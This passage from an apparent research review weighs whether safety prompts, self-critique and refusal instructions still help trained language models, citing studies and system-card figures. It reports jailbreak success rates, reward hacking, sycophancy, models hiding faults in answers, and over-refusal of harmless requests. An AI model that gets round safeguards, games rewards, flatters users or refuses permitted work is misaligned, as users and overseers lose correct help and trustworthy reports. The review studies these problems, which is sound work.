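In FrozenLake, a developer willing to keep the prompt would lose 16 points by anchoring, which adds only about one point when the prompt is absent. Wang and colleagues describe the Qwen2.5-7B result as the only notable trade-off among the question settings, but Llama-3.2-3B lost more accuracy with the prompt on hateful text (3.1 points, against 2.0 for Qwen2.5-7B). Llama's context harm still improved, from 4.8% to 2.0%, because that measure includes answers the prompt makes wrong but not answers it corrects. Wang and colleagues suggest adjusting the anchor to how much of the prompt the model has absorbed.

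### Why Prompt Baking found the opposite

Two years earlier, Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) had reported in *Prompt Baking* that restoring a distilled prompt could improve results further. They trained a Llama 3 model to respond without a prompt as it did when given worked examples with step-by-step reasoning. On two maths benchmarks and a coding one, putting the examples back gave higher accuracy than the original model had achieved with them. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the retrained model with the examples restored scored 81.0%, against the 79.6% Meta had published for the original model with the same examples and set-up. On another maths set the gain was 0.7 points. Each score is an average of three training runs, but the gains are small.

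The teams disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Bhargava and colleagues compare the re-prompted model with the original prompted model (D with B in the four-cell table), while Wang and colleagues measure context harm by comparing the trained model with and without the prompt (D with C). This doesn't fully explain the disagreement, since most of Wang and colleagues' models also did worse with the prompt after training than before it.

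The training methods differ. Bhargava and colleagues trained on answers written by the prompted model and used forward KL. They also left the original weights unchanged and trained a small add-on (LoRA), whereas Wang and colleagues changed all the weights. A smaller change may do less damage to how the model processes its prompt. No study has varied these choices one at a time, so it is unclear which of them matters.

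The kind of prompt is another plausible reason. A model can still copy from worked examples after training, and some instructions can be followed to a greater degree. One of the distilled instructions was to be always sad, and a model that is already sad can become sadder. Bhargava and colleagues also distilled instructions repeatedly, restoring the prompt to the teacher as it changed, and report accuracy gains of 15–40% over the original prompted model on instruction-following tasks. This suggests that the effects of training and prompting can add up. A multiple-choice question has one right answer, which leaves little room for a stronger effect. Restoring a safety prompt might stop some remaining harmful answers, or it might add to over-refusal, but neither team tested this.

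### After reinforcement learning on outcomes

Two studies of agents come closer to the reinforcement learning that developers now use, though neither concerns safety. In *SKILL0*, Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained models to do simulated household chores, rewarding them mainly for finishing the task. The models began with written instructions for each type of chore, which the researchers withdrew in three stages during training. Afterwards, the instructions were close to redundant. A 3-billion-weight model completed 87.9% of chores without them and 86.3% with them. On a shopping task, restoring the instructions lowered the success rate by 2.3 points, or three tasks in 128, but slightly raised the average score, which gives credit for partly matching products.

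Withdrawing the instructions during training mattered a great deal. When Lu and colleagues instead kept all of them in place throughout, performance fell by about 12 points once they were removed. Those models had learned through reinforcement learning to use the instructions and had never been trained without them.

In *SKILLC*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had the model attempt each task both with and without the instructions during training, and gave extra credit for succeeding without them. The instructions helped a lot at first, but their benefit fell to zero midway through training, and the model ended up doing slightly worse with them than without them. Lin and colleagues also ran the SKILL0 method on a different 7-billion-weight model, where the instructions still helped substantially throughout training. The same method can therefore make one model nearly independent of its instructions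 but leave another reliant on them.

### Training a model to ignore added text

No-context anchoring is one of several methods called consistency training. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) uses pairs of requests, one clean and one with added text such as a jailbreak (wording designed to get past a model's refusals) or a hint about which answer the user wants. The model answers the clean request and is then trained to give the same answer when the added text is present.

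A prompt used only during training can bring back bad behaviour when someone restores it. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports that consistency training cut this behaviour to near zero in three models with the prompt restored.

Gautam and colleagues also found a case where training made a model's answers less acceptable. They trained a 27-billion-weight Gemma model to stay calm when a user kept rejecting its answers, then tested it with biographical facts about people such as Hitler added to the context, which can lead a model to adopt the person's views. When the facts came before the question, training raised the average score for acceptable answers from 52.6 to 62.5 out of 100. When they came after the question, training lowered it from 77.8 to 48.0. The researchers also report that the calmness training raised the success rate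 of jailbreaks from 49% to 87%, but their appendix gives the same figures as refusal rates, which would mean the training made the model more resistant to them.

The results of consistency training depend on the quality of the answers it copies. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested it on models deliberately trained to misbehave. The two methods that used paired requests reduced reward hacking by about 50 percentage points and emergent misalignment (broad bad behaviour learned from narrow training) by about 17. But they increased sycophancy (here, confirming a user's wrong answer to a maths problem) by 10 and 19 points, although the smaller increase was not statistically reliable. These models were already sycophantic, so their answers to clean requests often contained the fault that training was supposed to remove.

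The same risk applies to anchoring a safety prompt. In the bank example, the line still helped one of the trained assistants, which leaked 20 addresses without it and 5 with it. Anchoring would make the prompted assistant behave more like the unprompted one, raising its leaks from 5 towards 20. The bank would first need to train the assistant to leak less without the line.

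## Does asking a model to criticise its own answer still help?

Self-critique prompts make a model review an answer it has already written. The review can fix a bad draft but can also make a good one worse, so its value depends on how good the drafts are. Training has improved the drafts a great deal since developers first used the technique.

### Constitutional AI

The best-known version comes from Constitutional AI, a training method named after the short list of written principles that guides it. Bai and colleagues began with a model trained by RLHF only to be helpful, so its answers to harmful requests were usually harmful. They put each answer through the loop of critique and revision described earlier four times, picking one of 16 principles at random each time. In the wifi example, the model first recommended a hacking app. Its critique was that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's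 privacy and might be illegal, and its revision advised against it. The model sometimes wrote a revision when it should have written a critique, so the prompt included worked examples of both.

To make training data, the researchers kept each request with its revised answers and discarded the critiques and instructions. They did this for about 183,000 harmful requests, three quarters of them written by a model. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on this data, mixed with ordinary helpful answers to keep it helpful. In a second stage, a model judged which of two answers better fitted a principle, and reinforcement learning used these judgements in place of human judgements about harm. Crowdworkers rated the second-stage models as clearly more harmless than the first-stage ones.

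Bai and colleagues also checked whether the loop needed its critique step. They scored the answers for harmlessness with a model trained on human judgements. The first revision removed most of the harm and later ones raised the score further, although a separate helpfulness score fell. When the models were asked to revise without a critique, small ones did worse but large ones did almost as well. The critiques from the largest model, with 52 billion weights, were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. In large models, the request to remove harmful content seems to account for most of the improvement, and the critique adds little. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

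All of this describes a model with no harmlessness training. The finished model writes much safer drafts, which leave a critique less to repair.

### Moral self-correction

In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested whether models would avoid biased answers when told to. The instruction came before the answer, so "self-correction" here did not mean revising a draft. They used models with between 810 million and 175 billion weights, saved at various points from 50 to 1,000 steps of RLHF. They asked each question in three forms: on its own, with a line such as "Please ensure that your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes", and with that line plus a request to reason first about how to avoid bias.

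One test question was about which of two people, a grandson and grandfather trying to book a cab on an app, was uncomfortable with the phone. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. In the largest model, the instruction alone cut the bias score by about 43%, and the instruction and reasoning step together cut it by about 84%.

Ganguli and colleagues concluded that the ability emerges at 22 billion weights. The cab test is weak evidence for that threshold, because smaller models showed almost no bias for an instruction to remove. A test of gendered pronouns supports it better, because models of every size followed occupational stereotypes but only those with at least 22 billion weights responded to the instruction. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) disputes the threshold.

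A third test shows how training can change a prompt's effect. The model advised a law professor on whether to admit a student, and the researchers changed only the student's race. After 50 steps of RLHF, the largest model was about 15 percentage points less likely to admit a Black student than a white one, with or without the instruction to be fair. After 600 steps, the instruction closed the gap. After 1,000 steps, it overcorrected, giving Black students an advantage of about 10 points, while the model without the instruction still slightly favoured white students. A developer who had tuned the wording at 600 steps would have had to tune it again by 1,000.

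*Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) questions whether models exercise moral judgement when they correct themselves. In its tests of behaviour and internal activity, the models were not morally sensitive and made poor use of outside feedback. Ganguli and colleagues' results do not depend on either ability, because an instruction given in advance can change an answer without the model having to criticise anything.

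### Right answers turned wrong

In mathematics and common-sense reasoning, self-critique often does harm. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer for problems, and then answer again in the light of the review. Earlier researchers had reported large gains from this procedure, but they had used the known solution to stop the process once the model was right, so it never had a chance to spoil a correct answer. With that help, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on the school maths set GSM8K. Without it, all four models did worse after reviewing. The figures are percentages correct for the first answer, then after one and two reviews:

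| Model | School maths | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 / 75.1 / 74.7 | 75.8 / 38.1 / 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 / 91.5 / 89.0 | 82.0 / 79.5 / 80.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5 / 88.0 / 90.0 | 84.0 / 81.5 / 83.0 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 62.0 / 43.5 / 36.5 | 64.0 / 37.5 / 36.5 |

Every model except GPT-3.5 answered only 200 questions per test, so the one- and two-point drops could be chance, but the collapses are too large for that. Huang and colleagues' explanation for GPT-3.5's fall on the common-sense questions is that the wrong options usually look relevant, so asking the model to find problems with its answer pushes it towards one of them.

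Huang and colleagues also found that some reported gains from self-correction came from badly written first prompts. In one earlier experiment, the model had to write a text using all of 20 to 30 given concepts, but only the review prompt made clear that it had to use every one. When they repeated the experiment, self-correction raised concept coverage from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they put the requirement in the first prompt, coverage was 81.8% before self-correction and 75.1% after.

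The same objection applies to Constitutional AI's loop, in which the model saw no principle until it had finished its first answer. To test whether a safety review adds anything, a developer should first put the safety rule in the original prompt. Huang and colleagues do expect self-criticism to work better for safety than for reasoning, because models can often tell that an answer is inappropriate even when they cannot find the error in a calculation.

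### Counting repairs and losses

Let a be the share of first answers that are right, f the share of wrong answers the review fixes, and s the share of right answers it spoils. Then:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) · f − a · s

Suppose a review fixes 20% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones. These are the results for three invented models, each answering 1,000 questions:

| Right at first | Fixed | Spoiled | Net change |
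|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 80 | 30 | +50 |
| 800 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 960 | 8 | 48 | −40 |

The review is equally good in every row. It helps the weakest model but harms the strongest, because the strongest has few wrong answers to fix and many right ones that the review could make wrong. The corrections and new errors cancel out when a = f / (f + s), which is 80% here.

In practice, f and s also change with training. The errors that remain in a strong model may be harder to fix, which lowers f. But a strong model may also change right answers less often, which lowers s. In the experiments above, GPT-4 changed its answers less often than GPT-3.5. A self-critique prompt remains useful only if s falls fast enough to offset the shrinking number of errors.

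### Training a model to correct itself

Reinforcement learning can bring s down. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash 500 competition maths problems. After each answer they told it that there might be an error and asked it to correct the error, if any. They compared several ways of training the model, including their own method, SCoRe. The figures are percentages of all problems:

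| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| SFT on wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Reinforcement learning on one attempt | 61.8 | 59.4 | – | – |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only a single answer, reduced the loss caused by the prompt from 11.2 points to 2.4, but only SCoRe produced a substantial gain.

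Rewarding the second attempt alone did not work either. A model can earn full marks on the training problems by learning to correct its errors, or by getting the first attempt right and then repeating it, and training drifted towards repetition. SCoRe counters this in two stages. In the first, it rewards good second attempts while holding the first attempts close to those of the original model, so that there are still errors to practise on. In the second, it rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the second attempt earns:

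r₂ + α · (r₂ − r₁)

A revision scores 1 + α if it corrects a wrong answer, 1 if it keeps a right answer, 0 if it leaves a wrong answer wrong, and −α if it makes a right answer wrong.

Before SCoRe training, reviewing its own answers lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 points. After training, it raised accuracy by 4.4 points. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones. By the formula above, review would leave accuracy unchanged at a first-attempt accuracy of about 24% for the original model and about 86% for the trained one. Review helped more on a coding test, where it raised the trained model's accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6% and the model fixed many more errors than before training.

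### Reflection in reasoning models

Reasoning models often review their work without a prompt, for example by writing "Wait" partway through a calculation and rechecking a step. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested how well unprompted correction works in seven models. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, the researchers inserted an error, and the model continued from there. On GSM8K, the accuracy of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 fell from 96.4% to 89.3%. Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model, started at the same score but fell to 43.1%, and a model with 7 billion weights fell from 88.0% to 10.8%. Because even ordinary models sometimes recovered, Silver and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning amplifies an existing ability. R1 is also by far the largest of the seven,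 so its lead may not come from training alone.

Models are much worse at catching their own errors than errors inserted into their reasoning. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of four open models. On school maths, three of them rarely corrected the error in their visible reasoning, but in 55–78% of cases they reached a wrong conclusion there and still gave the right final answer. When nothing was inserted, the same models gave the right final answer after mistaken reasoning on at most 1.9% of all questions, or about 11% of the questions where the reasoning had gone wrong.

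This measures only the step from finished reasoning to final answer, so it misses errors the model corrected while reasoning. The final answer almost always matched the conclusion already reached in the reasoning. Models may detect inserted errors more easily than their own because they would have been unlikely to write the inserted ones. Phan and colleagues also found a pattern of internal activity that accompanied recovery from inserted errors. Strengthening it made the models better at spotting mistakes, so they may have some ability to criticise that they do not normally use.

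Weaker models gain more from an explicit critique. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) had a model write eight solutions to a maths problem, put each through four rounds of rewriting, critique and correction, and take a majority vote. Removing the critiques lowered the average score across five tests by 3.8 points for a general Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, and by 1.9 points for a maths-trained Qwen model with 7 billion weights. Two of the tests have only 30 problems each, so a single problem changes the score by over three points, but the smaller model lost more on four of the five tests.

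As in Constitutional AI, rewriting mattered more than criticism. On the largest of the maths tests, the small model scored 29.4% by voting on eight first attempts, 55.6% with rewriting but no critique, and 58.0% with both. The full procedure also calls the model 104 times per problem, compared with eight for the vote. Huang and colleagues compared methods using equal numbers of answers and found voting more accurate. On GSM8K, three copies of GPT-3.5 debating over two rounds scored 83.0% with nine answers in total, while a vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

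### Criticism and sycophancy

A request to reconsider can also suggest that the answer was wrong, which encourages sycophancy, the tendency to give way to the user. In *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), models answered science questions and then received a scripted user comment that challenged the answer, asked for a check, or agreed with it. None of the comments contained the solution. On biomedical questions, the large model Qwen3-max changed 4.65% of all its answers from wrong to right and 6.98% from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell from 51.2% to 48.8%. It changed about one in seven of its initially correct answers to wrong ones. The test appears to have had only 172 questions, which would make the net loss four answers.

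Xu and colleagues found that rewarding only the final answer barely improved how a 9-billion-parameter model responded to criticism, presumably because the model earned the same reward for correcting itself as for being right all along. Their method, ReCrit, instead scores how the answer changes after criticism: 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.6 for keeping a right one, −0.1 for staying wrong and −1 for abandoning a right answer.

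In a 4-billion-weight model, this training raised average accuracy after criticism from 38.2% to 51.5%. The model changed its answers more often, usually for the better. Averaged over three tests, the share of questions where it corrected a wrong answer rose from 0.3% to 19.1%, while the share where it spoiled a right one rose from 1.4% to 5.5%. Part of the gain came from a second model, trained separately, that chose the final answer from the exchange.

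The criticism here came from a user, but a standing instruction such as "find the problems with your answer" also implies that there are problems, so a neutral wording is safer. Kumar and colleagues found that the untrained Gemini model's score fell by 11.2 points with their own correction prompt but by only 1.0 with Self-Refine, an older method in which the model writes feedback before revising.

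### Over-verification in Claude Opus 5

Model developers still recommend self-checks for most current models. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* advises asking Claude to verify its answer against stated criteria before it finishes, and reports that this catches errors "reliably", especially in code and maths. The guide makes an exception for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* advises deleting lines such as "double-check your answer" and instructions to have a subagent (a helper copy of the model) verify the work, because the model already checks its own work and these lines make it check too much. According to Anthropic, removing them saves tokens with no loss of quality.

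On Opus 5, the self-check prompt is redundant for quality and adds time and expense, so it is mildly counterproductive overall, as one would expect of a model that has internalised the habit. But the general guide does not make the same exception for Claude Opus 5.5, the next model in the line, so developers cannot assume that the prompt is redundant on every newer model. Neither guide gives figures, and both concern the quality of ordinary work, so they do not justify removing a check on harmful content without testing the effect.

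### Safety outcomes and confessions

The maths results do not carry over directly to safety, because safety errors are not equally serious. Suppose a trained model gives 20 harmful answers to 1,000 requests, and a critique step fixes half of them but turns 2% of the good answers into needless refusals. The critique removes 10 harmful answers and adds about 20 refusals. That is a loss by the accuracy formula, but a clear gain if one harmful answer is as bad as ten needless refusals. A developer could reduce the needless refusals by running the critique only on requests that a filter has flagged as risky.

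These numbers are invented because the experiments that could supply them are missing. Bai and colleagues measured harm before safety training, Ganguli and colleagues measured bias without having the model draft an answer first, and the later studies above measured whether answers were correct. A direct test would count a current reasoning model's harmful answers and over-refusals with and without a critique step.

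OpenAI has tried a related idea, in which the model reports on its answer but does not revise it. In late 2025, its researchers trained a version of GPT-5 to write a confession on request, after its main answer, describing any way it had broken its instructions or rules. They scored the confession only for honesty, and this score did not affect the answer's score, so the model was not penalised for admitting to a shortcut. They tested the model in situations that invited reward hacking, scheming, invented facts and ignored instructions. When the model hid a fault in its answer, it often admitted the fault in its confession.

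Training made the confessions only modestly more honest, which suggests that asking for a confession was already enough to produce many admissions. A confession does not change the answer, so it cannot make a good answer worse. However, it protects nobody until a person or another program acts on it, and a model cannot confess to a mistake it has not noticed.

### Critics other than the model

Self-critique helps least when the gaps or biases that caused a mistake also keep the model from noticing it. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods that improve models through written feedback, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out that a model cannot learn a new fact through introspection. They cite evidence that a separately trained critic improves reasoning more than the model's own comments do. Debate between several models helps only if the models are really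 different, because copies with the same biases tend to agree on the same mistake.

Outside evidence avoids much of this problem. Huang and colleagues doubt self-correction, but they recommend giving a model the results of running its code, or letting it use a search engine or calculator. Anthropic advises developers to give Claude tools for checking long tasks. For agents that handle payments or customer records, it recommends instructing them to report a check as done only if a tool result from the same session showed it. It adds that this instruction guides the model but doesn't enforce anything, so a person should approve every call to a tool that can move money.

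According to Tayal and colleagues, a model may still blame the wrong cause even when it receives an accurate error report. The approach also needs something to check against, which safety questions often lack. In the bank example, a program could compare each outgoing message with the customer database and catch a leaked address whether or not the assistant had noticed it. But deciding whether an explanation of a dangerous chemical reaction is too detailed requires judgement, not a database lookup. For such decisions, a critic trained differently from the assistant is less likely to repeat its mistake.

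## Do refusal instructions in the system prompt still reduce harm?

Training now teaches models to refuse users' harmful requests without being told to, but in most published comparisons a refusal instruction still prevents at least half of the remaining harmful answers. It also makes models refuse more harmless requests, though how many more varies widely between models. Instructions that forbid an agent's own misconduct are a separate matter.

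### Self-reminders and Llama 2's default prompt

By 2023, RLHF had taught ChatGPT to refuse many plainly worded harmful requests, but reminders in the prompt still helped with wordings that its training had not covered well. In *Defending ChatGPT against Jailbreak Attack via Self-Reminders*, Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) placed each user request between two reminders that ChatGPT should answer responsibly and produce nothing harmful or misleading. The success rate of jailbreak attacks fell from 67.21% to 19.34%.

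Meta released Llama 2 in the same year with a default system prompt that told the model to be helpful but safe, and listed kinds of content to avoid. Meta had already distilled safety prompts into the model and trained it with RLHF, so the default prompt asked for caution that the weights already supplied. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measured what this did to harmless requests. It contains 250 safe questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. These are Llama 2's refusals of the safe questions, in per cent:

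| | Full refusal | Partial refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the default prompt | 14.0 | 15.6 | 29.6 |
| With the default prompt | 38.0 | 21.6 | 59.6 |

The prompt doubled the over-refusal, so deleting it could solve only half of the problem. The rest needed different training. Within weeks of the release, Meta stopped applying the prompt by default, explaining that overly broad instructions to be cautious can cause false refusals. It kept the prompt as an example for developers who wanted to experiment.

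### The claude.ai system prompt

The most direct evidence on current models is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which describes the company's tests of that model. It gives many safety results in two settings, which are cells C and D of the four-cell table. The first is the API, which developers use to build the model into their own products, with no system prompt. The second is claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer app, with a near-final version of the app's system prompt. Anthropic left out its additional production safeguards, such as real-time monitoring, in both settings.

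The harmful requests cover 16 policy areas in seven languages, and an answer passes if it does not facilitate the harm. The harmless requests cover the same sensitive subjects but are appropriate to answer. Anthropic repeated the comparison in its card for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1. The figures below are percentages, first without and then with the system prompt:

| Model | Harmful requests: failed answers | Harmless requests: refusals |
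|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 2.54 / 1.21 | 0.35 / 0.55 |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.35 / 0.80 | 0.59 / 1.54 |
| Opus 5 | 3.66 / 1.46 | 0.09 / 0.47 |
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33 / 0.47 | 0.00 / 0.34 |

The prompt still helps all four models. It cut Opus 4.8's failures by about half and Fable 5.1's by about 90%, and any increase in over-refusal was less than one percentage point.

Whether the prompt is worth using depends on what users ask. With Opus 5, it prevents 22 failures per 1,000 harmful requests and adds about four refusals per 1,000 harmless but sensitive ones. These effects balance when a service receives about six such harmless requests for every harmful one, or about 14 with Fable 5.1. Most services probably receive a higher proportion of harmless requests than that, so the needless refusals would outnumber the prevented failures. But if one harmful answer is as bad as ten needless refusals, the balance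 points rise to about 58 to one for Opus 5 and 143 to one for Fable 5.1.

In these figures, the prompt matters more with each new model. Without it, failures rise from 2.54% in Opus 4.8 to 3.66% in Opus 5 and 5.33% in Fable 5.1, while over-refusals fall to zero, so the prompt has more harm left to prevent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, also reports a slightly lower harmless rate than Opus 5's, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. The trend is only suggestive, because these are different models rather than successive stages of one.

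Many of the failures are also mild. Anthropic grades this test conservatively, and many of Fable 5.1's failed answers discouraged drug use but included procedural detail. In one case the model declined to name an injection dose and then explained how to make an injection safer. That answer might suit a charity that works with drug users but not a general consumer app. System prompts let the two set different limits while using the same model.

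The comparison can't isolate the effect of the safety lines because it tests the whole claude.ai prompt. For Opus 5, the API figures average runs with and without thinking (a chain of thought before the answer), while claude.ai always uses thinking, so thinking may account for part of the improvement. Fable 5.1 uses thinking in both settings, so its larger improvement is better evidence that the prompt helps. Anthropic also revises the prompt in response to its own test results, so the prompt may do less for kinds of request that the tests don't cover.

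The results for an older model, Claude Fable 5, suggest that wording matters. Its harmless rate without a prompt is 96.94% in both cards, but its rate on claude.ai is 98.51% in the Opus 5 card and 99.54% in the later one. A revised system prompt is the likelier explanation, because the routine test updates to which Anthropic attributes changes in older models' scores would normally change the scores without a prompt too. If so, the new wording removed about two thirds of the remaining failures, while over-refusal on claude.ai rose only from 0.49% to 0.59%.

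### Long conversations

The prompt has much larger effects in long conversations. To test these, Anthropic has one of its models play a user who follows a written persona and set of tactics, and gradually steers the conversation towards harm. The score is the percentage of conversations in which the tested model behaves appropriately throughout:

| Test | Opus 5: without / with | Fable 5.1: without / with |
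|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 86 / 99 | 84 / 100 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 69 / 90 | 60 / 94 |

Fable 5.1's gain of 34 points on the self-harm scores is well beyond the margins of error, which are at most 14 points. On single harmful requests about child safety, by contrast, Opus 5 passed every time with or without the prompt. The prompt is therefore useful in conversations where the harm emerges slowly, but redundant for blunt requests. Anthropic's reviewers found that Fable 5.1 sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. Training on single requests might not correct either fault.

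Prompts also let developers fix a problem quickly. Shortly before Fable 5.1's release, Anthropic found that the model sometimes validated self-harm as a way of coping. The company added a line to the claude.ai prompt steering the model away from describing self-harm as effective, even when the user says it is. This partly solved the problem.

Such fixes can last longer than intended. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, describes prompt updates for weaknesses in child safety and self-harm, with training fixes to follow in later models. Scores without a system prompt do not yet show a clear improvement. On self-harm they were 58% for Fable 5, 69% for Opus 5 and 60% for Fable 5.1. On child safety they were 88%, 86% and 84%, in the same order. Developers who use the API without a system prompt get no benefit from these updates, and Anthropic encourages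 developers to write comparable safeguards.

Some tests show no benefit from the system prompt. On its Transparency Hub, a public summary of its testing, Anthropic (2026) reports that the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 behaved appropriately in 99% of long conversations about election misuse through the API and 98% on claude.ai, which adds a system prompt. Its predecessor, Haiku 4.5, scored 93% and 87%. The prompt seems redundant for the newer model and may have made the older one behave worse, although the summary gives no margin of error for the six-point drop.

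The same summary contains a comparison close to the full four-cell table, though it concerns political fairness instead of harmful requests. Anthropic gave two successive Sonnet models 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair asking for the same thing from opposite political perspectives. A grader then scored how evenly the model treated the two sides and how often it acknowledged other points of view:

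| Measure | Sonnet 5: without / with | Sonnet 5.5: without / with |
|---|---|---|
| Even-handed treatment | 86.2 / 95.7 | 97.9 / 99.0 |
| Acknowledging other views | 45.7 / 52.9 | 41.4 / 60.2 |

Between the two releases, the prompt's effect on even-handedness shrank from 9.5 points to 1.1 because the newer model was already even-handed without the prompt. The prompt's effect on acknowledging other views grew from 7.2 points to 18.8. Anthropic may also have changed the prompt, so training may not explain all of the difference.

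### The cost in over-refusal

Anthropic's tests leave a safety prompt little to prevent, because the models fail only a few per cent of the time. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, used a harder test, in which the model has to work out for itself that a request has a harmful goal. They then added a system prompt asking it to consider the potential harm of the combined information before answering. To measure the cost, they gave the same models 100 harmless but sensitive questions at three context lengths. The figures are percentages, without and with the prompt:

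| Model | Harmful requests: safe answers | Harmless requests: refusals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b | 68 / 97 | 4.7 / 11.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 / 76 | 3.3 / 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78 / 99 | 2.3 / 13.3 |

All three models became much safer with the prompt. GPT-5.2, the safest model without it, had the largest increase in refusals on harmless trials, from about seven in 300 to about 40. GPT-4.1, the least safe without it, went from about ten to five, a change small enough to be chance. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but this is what one would expect if prompting and training push in the same direction.

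Both columns would look worse under stricter scoring. An automated judge rated each answer from 1 to 5, and an answer to a harmful request counted as unsafe only if it scored 5, meaning it fully met the harmful goal. Partial help therefore counted as safe, and only complete refusals of harmless questions counted as over-refusal.

Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless questions. Fu and colleagues tested two versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that other researchers had trained for safety. The share of safe answers to harmful requests rose from 34.2% to 82.3% in the first version and 55.0% in the second. But refusals of safe XSTest questions also rose, from 1.6% to 41.2% in the first and 36.4% in the second. The system prompt caused much smaller increases in refusals of harmless questions, although it was tested on different models and different questions.

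### How the prompt and the training add up

A simple model shows why a safety prompt can become more costly after training. Suppose that for any request the model has certain odds of refusing, and that the prompt and the safety training each multiply those odds by ten:

odds of refusal = original odds × training factor × prompt factor

Multiplying odds is the same as adding a fixed amount to their logarithm, and log-odds are the scale on which language models add up influences on a choice between two tokens. In this invented example, the untrained model refuses half of harmful requests (odds of 1 to 1) and 1% of harmless requests that sound alarming (about 1 to 100):

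| | Harmful requests refused | Alarming but harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Neither training nor prompt | 50% | 1% |
| Training or prompt | 91% | 9% |
| Both | 99% | 50% |

The first tenfold increase in the odds of refusal stops 41 percentage points of harmful answers and adds eight points of over-refusal. The second stops only eight more points of harmful answers and adds another 41 of over-refusal. This holds whether the prompt or the training comes first. After training, the prompt is as strong as it was before, but most of the requests it now affects are harmless. Llama 2's default prompt seems to have had this problem.

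*On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports some evidence for a general push of this kind. Safety prompts typically moved the models' internal representations of both harmful and harmless requests in a direction associated with refusal. The models could already distinguish the two kinds of request without the prompt, so its main effect was to make them more likely to refuse. The researchers then optimised a prompt, stored as numbers instead of words, to move harmful requests towards refusal and harmless ones away from it.

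Contrastive decoding makes the strength of a prompt adjustable. At each token the model computes its probabilities twice, with and without the safety prompt, and the program exaggerates the difference:

score of token v = (1 + α) · log p(v | prompt) − α · log p(v | no prompt)

With α at 0, this is ordinary prompting. In the invented example, setting α to 1 would square the prompt's factor, from 10 to 100, while setting it to −0.5 would reduce the factor to about 3.2. At −0.5, the trained model would refuse 97% of harmful requests and 24% of the alarming but harmless ones, compared with 99% and 50% with α at 0. A developer who has retrained a model can therefore look for a weaker setting before giving up on the prompt. *ROSE Doesn't Do That* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2024) used a related method that contrasts a safety prompt with a prompt written to elicit bad answers, and reported safety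 scores up to 13.98% higher.

The example assumes that the prompt pushes the model toward refusal equally on every request, which is not always true. In Fu and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1 gave safe answers far more often with the prompt and did not refuse more harmless questions. Their prompt asked the model to consider possible harm, so a model could judge each request more carefully instead of refusing more. This may also be why adding a description of what is harmful tends to be safer than adding a general call for caution, though no study cited here has compared the two on the same trained model.

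Training can also teach a model to distinguish harmful requests from those that only sound alarming, and a blunt prompt then causes fewer needless refusals. Suppose a trained model refused 99% of harmful requests and 0.1% of alarming but harmless ones. Adding the same prompt would raise those rates to 99.9% and 1%. Claude's results look more like this example than like Llama 2's results.

To train models to refuse selectively, *Refuse without Refusal* splits the refusals in safety training data into two parts, a stock phrase declining to help and an explanation of what is wrong with the request. The paper found that the stock phrases encouraged models to rely on superficial cues, such as an alarming word. Models trained only on the explanations refused fewer harmless requests and remained about as safe. Unlike a stock phrase such as "I can't help with that", an explanation has to mention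 what makes the particular request harmful. The finding suggests a similar approach to prompts, in which the developer gives the reason for each rule.

### Keeping the prompt as a backup

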